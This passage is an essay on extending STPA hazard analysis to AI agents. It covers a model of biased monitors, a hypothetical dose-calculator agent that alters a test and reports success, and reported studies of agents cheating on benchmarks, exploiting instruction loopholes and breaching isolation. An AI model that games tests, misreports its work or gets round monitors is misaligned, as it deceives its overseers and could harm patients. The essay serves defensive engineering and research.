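Another result shows how a reward could cancel a known bias. Let θ be the right action in a given situation and a the action the AI takes. People lose (a − θ)² when it is wrong. The AI has a bias b, so it prefers θ + b, and its own payoff is −(a − θ − b)². If the designer adds a reward of −2ba, the total is

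−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² + terms that don't depend on a

The AI's best choice is now θ. If the gentle Autobrake always braked 1 metre per second squared too softly, b would be −1, and a reward of 2 for each extra metre per second squared of deceleration would correct it without anyone retraining its original preference. This works only if Autobrake weighs the added reward against that preference, and a trained network may not respond to such a reward.

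The designer also has to know the bias b. Bergemann and colleagues therefore consider a weaker AI that observes the stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading its chain of thought, and sets the stronger AI's reward. But this monitor may have its own bias w, and will steer the stronger AI to θ + w. Suppose the stronger AI has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and otherwise none, and the monitor has a bias of 0.1. Leaving the stronger AI alone gives people an average loss of 0.09p, while giving the monitor full control of its rewards gives them a loss of 0.01 every time. Of these two options, the monitor is better only if p is above about 11 per cent.

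Bergemann and colleagues then construct a list of rewards from which even a biased monitor will choose the right one. If the monitor reports the stronger system's bias truthfully, that system takes the right action. A false report results in a reward that leads the stronger system to take an extreme action in some situations, and the monitor dislikes that action far more than it likes getting its own way. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

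The proof assumes that the monitor never makes a mistake. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, as in one of the paper's illustrations. An honest monitor that misjudges the bias by 0.05 would cause an extreme action in 5 per cent of cases. An STPA analyst would classify those actions as unsafe and ask for a limiter that makes them impossible. But the limiter would also remove the threat that keeps a biased monitor honest, so the engineers would have to find another way to check its reports.

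## A worked analysis of an AI agent with a goal added to the model

A hypothetical software-maintenance agent is a good example for examining what a goal entry would add to STPA. A company sells hospitals a program that calculates doses of a painkiller, at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight up to a limit of 1,000 milligrams. After an update, the program ignores the limit and recommends 1,200 milligrams for a patient who weighs 80 kilograms. The program has tests, which are short pieces of code that run it and compare its answers with the expected ones, and one of them now fails. An engineer tells an AI agent to fix the program without altering the tests. The agent's developers trained it on many such repairs and scored it on whether the tests passed.

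The agent changes the test's expected answer from 1,000 milligrams to 1,200. All the tests now pass, and the agent reports the task complete.

Real agents have done much the same in experiments. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks in one set. The Claude models cheated on that set mostly by altering the tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks.

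### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysis starts from two losses: a patient is injured or dies, and hospitals lose a program they depend on. Two hazards can lead to these losses. The version that hospitals use may recommend doses above the limit, or it may have no working check of the limit, so nobody would notice if a later change broke it. "The agent cheats" is not a hazard, because it describes a cause rather than a state of the system.

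The control structure needs only four controllers.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Sets the agent's task and rules, and grants access to files | The agent's report and the test results |
| Other users at the company | Ask the agent for changes | The agent's replies |
| Agent | Edits files and reports the task complete | The contents of the files and the test results |
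| Release system | Installs the new version in hospitals | The agent's report and the test results |

The agent's report counts as a command because the release system acts on it. An analyst could also draw it as feedback to the engineer. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback usually makes little difference, because the fourth step of STPA would find the same problem and treat it as misleading feedback. A fuller diagram would include the agent's developers, but this company bought the agent and can't retrain it.

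The unsafe control action is that the agent reports the task complete after altering a test that checks the dose limit. This entry omits whether the program is still wrong, because the agent may have fixed it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave eight recent models nine programming problems with faulty tests. In 70 of the 95 runs where an agent altered a test file, its solution was correct anyway. If the maintenance agent fixed the program and also altered the test, patients would get the right doses for now, but the second hazard would remain.

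### Four explanations for the same report

**The agent believes the test is obsolete.** According to a comment in an old file, the limit applied only to a tablet that hospitals no longer use, and the agent assumes the comment is current. Its process model is wrong, so the analyst looks for better information to give the agent.

A belief of this kind may not be the whole explanation. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed what a test required and added a comment explaining why the original made no sense. It had good reason to object, since the researchers had made the test faulty on purpose, but its instructions were to stop and report faulty tests. Its belief explains why it thought the test needed changing, but not why it changed the test instead of reporting it.

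**The instruction is ambiguous.** The expected answers are in a separate data file, and the agent takes "the tests" to mean only the test code. It changes the data file and thinks it has followed the rule.

Roth and colleagues recorded similar reasoning. They put the solutions and tests for 89 tasks in a folder called "admin" and logged every agent that opened the files. Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents. After running two of the files, it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. The model may have honestly misunderstood the instruction, or it may have been looking for an interpretation that let it continue. An analyst can find out more by rewording the rule to prohibit both and running the task again.

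**The agent follows a user's request.** A colleague of the engineer wants the new version released that evening and asks the agent to update the expected answer. The agent has no instruction about whose requests take priority. STPA already covers this as an unsafe input from another controller.

The agent knows that the dose limit still applies and that the rule covers the data file, and nobody has asked it to change anything. It alters the test because that is the easiest way to get a pass. In the earlier notation, its beliefs b and decision rule d are sound, and only its goal g, getting a pass, differs from the one the engineer assigned.

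The table shows the constraint an analyst would naturally derive from each explanation, and whether that constraint would restrain an agent that pursues the pass mark.

| Why the agent alters the test | Cause in standard STPA | Constraint | Effect on an agent that pursues the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the test is obsolete | Inadequate process model | The agent must have a current record of which tests apply | Fails, because the agent already knows that the test applies |
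| It misreads the instruction | Inadequate process model | The instruction must name every file the agent may not change | Unreliable, because the agent already understands the rule |
| A user told it to | Unsafe input from another controller | The agent must accept changes to tests only from the engineer | Fails if the agent itself has to apply the rule |
| It pursues the pass mark | Control algorithm, by elimination | The agent must not be able to write to the tests that decide a release | Works |

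### Which constraints depend on the agent's goal

Removing the agent's write access works whichever explanation is true. An agent that thinks the test is obsolete has to ask someone to change it. An agent that misreads the instruction can't act on its misreading if the engineer has also protected the data file. The agent can't change the test even if the impatient colleague asks it to. The engineer could let the agent edit its own copy of the tests and have the release system use a protected copy. Zhong and colleagues similarly restored the original tests before they scored an agent's work.

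Clearer instructions are still worth having because they work very well in some conditions. On short programming problems, the strictest of Zhong and colleagues' four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85 per cent to 1 per cent. On harder tasks that involved several files, a stricter prompt cut it only from 66 to 54 per cent. Roth and colleagues also found large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 opened the folder's files in 23 to 35 per cent of runs when given no instruction about it, and an explicit ban reduced this to zero. The same ban reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7 to 16.3 per cent.

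An agent might give some weight to passing and some to obeying, with a firmer instruction changing the balance, so these results don't neatly separate agents that misunderstood from those that pursued the pass mark. But an engineer who relies on the instruction alone needs to know that it works on this model and this kind of task, and 54 per cent is far from good enough for a program that calculates doses.

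The engineer could also give the agent a way to report a faulty test. Gomez tried this with and without a written policy that prohibited cheating.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A way to report faults | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| A written policy and a way to report faults | 5.3% |

The combination didn't measurably reduce how many problems the agents solved. Runs in which an agent wrote the expected answers straight into its program fell from 50 to 4, but runs in which it altered a test file fell only from 35 to 15. Both Gemini models still cheated, but less often, and the other six models stopped. The study used only nine problems. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the improvement may come from that advice rather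 than the reporting tool.

A company that adopted the policy and the reporting route would therefore prevent many alterations, but it should still protect the test files. Even then, the maintenance agent could write a special case into the program that returns 1,000 milligrams for a patient of exactly 80 kilograms. The test would pass, and a patient of 81 kilograms would get a recommendation of 1,215 milligrams. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only stopped agents from altering them but not from writing special cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

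The company can avoid much of this trade-off by using two sets of tests: one that the agent can read while it works, and another, with different body weights, that the release system uses and the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement to study cheating. Each of its tasks has a scorer that the agent can read and in some settings edit, and a separate evaluator that recalculates the result in an isolated environment, using data the agent can't reach.

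Several protections together seem to work much better than one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of security measures in the agent's environment cut the rate of cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in how often agents completed their tasks. The most effective single measure, protecting the evaluation, reduced cheating by 41.5 per cent, and restricting access to files reduced it by 36.9 per cent. These measures work only if the agent can't break through them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the isolation that OpenAI had intended, so an analyst should treat "the agent cannot write to the tests" as a claim that needs evidence.

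### Three questions to add

An analyst could reach these conclusions more reliably by adding three questions to STPA's fourth step:

1. What else could this controller be pursuing?
2. Does the constraint survive if it is?
3. Does the feedback pass through the controller being judged?

Engineers used to software with a written specification might not think to ask about a goal that nobody specified. Harrington's prompts for human controllers are a precedent for prompting them to ask.

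After working through the standard causes, the analyst asks what goal the controller could be pursuing other than the assigned one. For the maintenance agent, the way training was scored suggests that the goal could be passing the tests. It could also be finishing quickly or pleasing whoever asked last. A candidate goal is worth writing down only if it would lead to different behavior from the assigned goal, in a way an engineer could check. An agent that wants to finish quickly should stop altering tests when an honest fix is just as fast, and one that wants to please the last person who asked should be easy for the impatient colleague to redirect.

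The analyst then considers whether each constraint would still work if the controller were pursuing one of those goals. This resembles the incentive check from principal-agent theory, but the analyst doesn't need to know how the agent would weigh rewards and penalties, only whether the constraint relies on the agent's cooperation. For example, "The agent must accept changes to tests only from the engineer" relies on cooperation if the rule is a sentence in the prompt, but not if the file system enforces it. An analyst who checks only the wording could easily miss this difference, because the wording is the same in both cases.

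The question about feedback concerns how the engineer and the release system learn whether the program is safe. Both rely on a report the agent wrote and test results it could change, so neither source is independent of the agent. Leveson and Thomas warn about sensors that give correct but misleading information, such as a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. "All tests passed" was also correct but misleading, though in this case the controller had caused it to be misleading.

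Established tests of AI systems have had this flaw. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, relied on test results from an environment that the agent's code could change. SWE-bench's designers presumably expected agents to work on the programming problems. They could have found the weakness by asking where the results came from, even before anyone knew whether an agent would exploit it.

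The reporting route that Gomez tested has a similar weakness, since the agent writes the reports. In her experiment, 153 of 154 reports correctly identified the fault. But the agents worked alone and had no obvious reason to file a false report, and Gomez recommends independent checks of what reports say where several agents interact. The engineer should therefore look at the test before changing it, even if the agent's previous reports were all correct.

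### What the questions cost

The most obvious drawback of adding goals is the extra work. If an analysis has 20 unsafe control actions by AI agents and 40 constraints, considering three possible goals for each agent produces 60 scenarios and 120 constraint checks. Ordinary STPA already produces many scenarios. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of an automated vehicle, found 103 distinct loss scenarios for one example hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, so the work was worthwhile, but a small company may not have five months for it.

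The analyst can save some of this work by checking each constraint against the most damaging goal first. If the constraint holds under that goal, the milder goals probably don't need separate checks. The file permissions in the example need one check, while the instruction not to alter the tests might need several.

The answers about goals will also involve guesswork. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on both benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks. On a third benchmark, none of the four cheated more than 2 per cent of the time. "Pursues the pass mark" may therefore describe an agent well in one setting and badly in another, so an analyst who copies the label from a published test could overstate or understate how strongly the agent pursues that goal.

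A wrong guess about the goal can do harm. An engineer who has decided that the agent is pursuing the pass mark may stop looking for the old comment about the tablet, and the comment would then mislead the next agent and possibly the next engineer. The analyst should therefore treat the goal as an additional explanation and still work through the ordinary ones.

The analyst can also never show that the list of goals is complete, so an empty entry for "other goals" would mean only that nobody had thought of one. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but they don't claim this for loss scenarios. The German study concludes that there is still no adequate way to check how thorough an STPA analysis has been. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and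 find different hazards. Questions about goals would probably increase this variation, because they depend more on the analyst's imagination than questions about sensors do.

### The case for leaving the template unchanged

A defender of standard STPA could argue that the maintenance agent didn't need a goal entry. Inverting the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the agent must not report the task complete after altering a test. The surest way to enforce this is to remove the agent's write access to the test files, and an engineer can see that without knowing why an agent might alter a test. Under STPA's worst-case approach, the engineer can't count on the agent's good behaviour, and the method's security questions would also lead the engineer to examine the test files.

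The experiments give this argument some support. The measures in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* worked by limiting what agents could do and required no theory of what the agents wanted. Leaving goals out also shortens the analysis and avoids arguments about motives that nobody can settle. An organisation that always enforces its constraints outside the controller would gain little from analysing the controller's goals.

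Most organisations can't do this for every constraint. If the company also wants the agent to write tests for new drugs, the agent needs to write to the test files, so the company can't use the simplest protection. It has to rely on some mixture of instructions, review and independent checks, and standard STPA doesn't prompt it to separate the measures that need the agent's cooperation from those that don't. A team could finish the standard analysis with a better record of current tests, a clearer instruction and a rule about who may approve changes, and believe it had addressed every listed cause, even though all three measures could fail if the agent pursued the pass mark.

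The questions about constraints and feedback therefore seem more valuable than the question about goals. An analyst can ask whether a constraint needs the controller's cooperation, or whether feedback passes through the controller, without guessing which goals the controller has. Asking about feedback also reveals problems with honest agents, whose tests may repeat the mistakes in their programs. For the new drugs, a pharmacist could work out the correct doses for a range of body weights without seeing the agent's tests, and the release system could compare the program's answers with the pharmacist's before installing the program.
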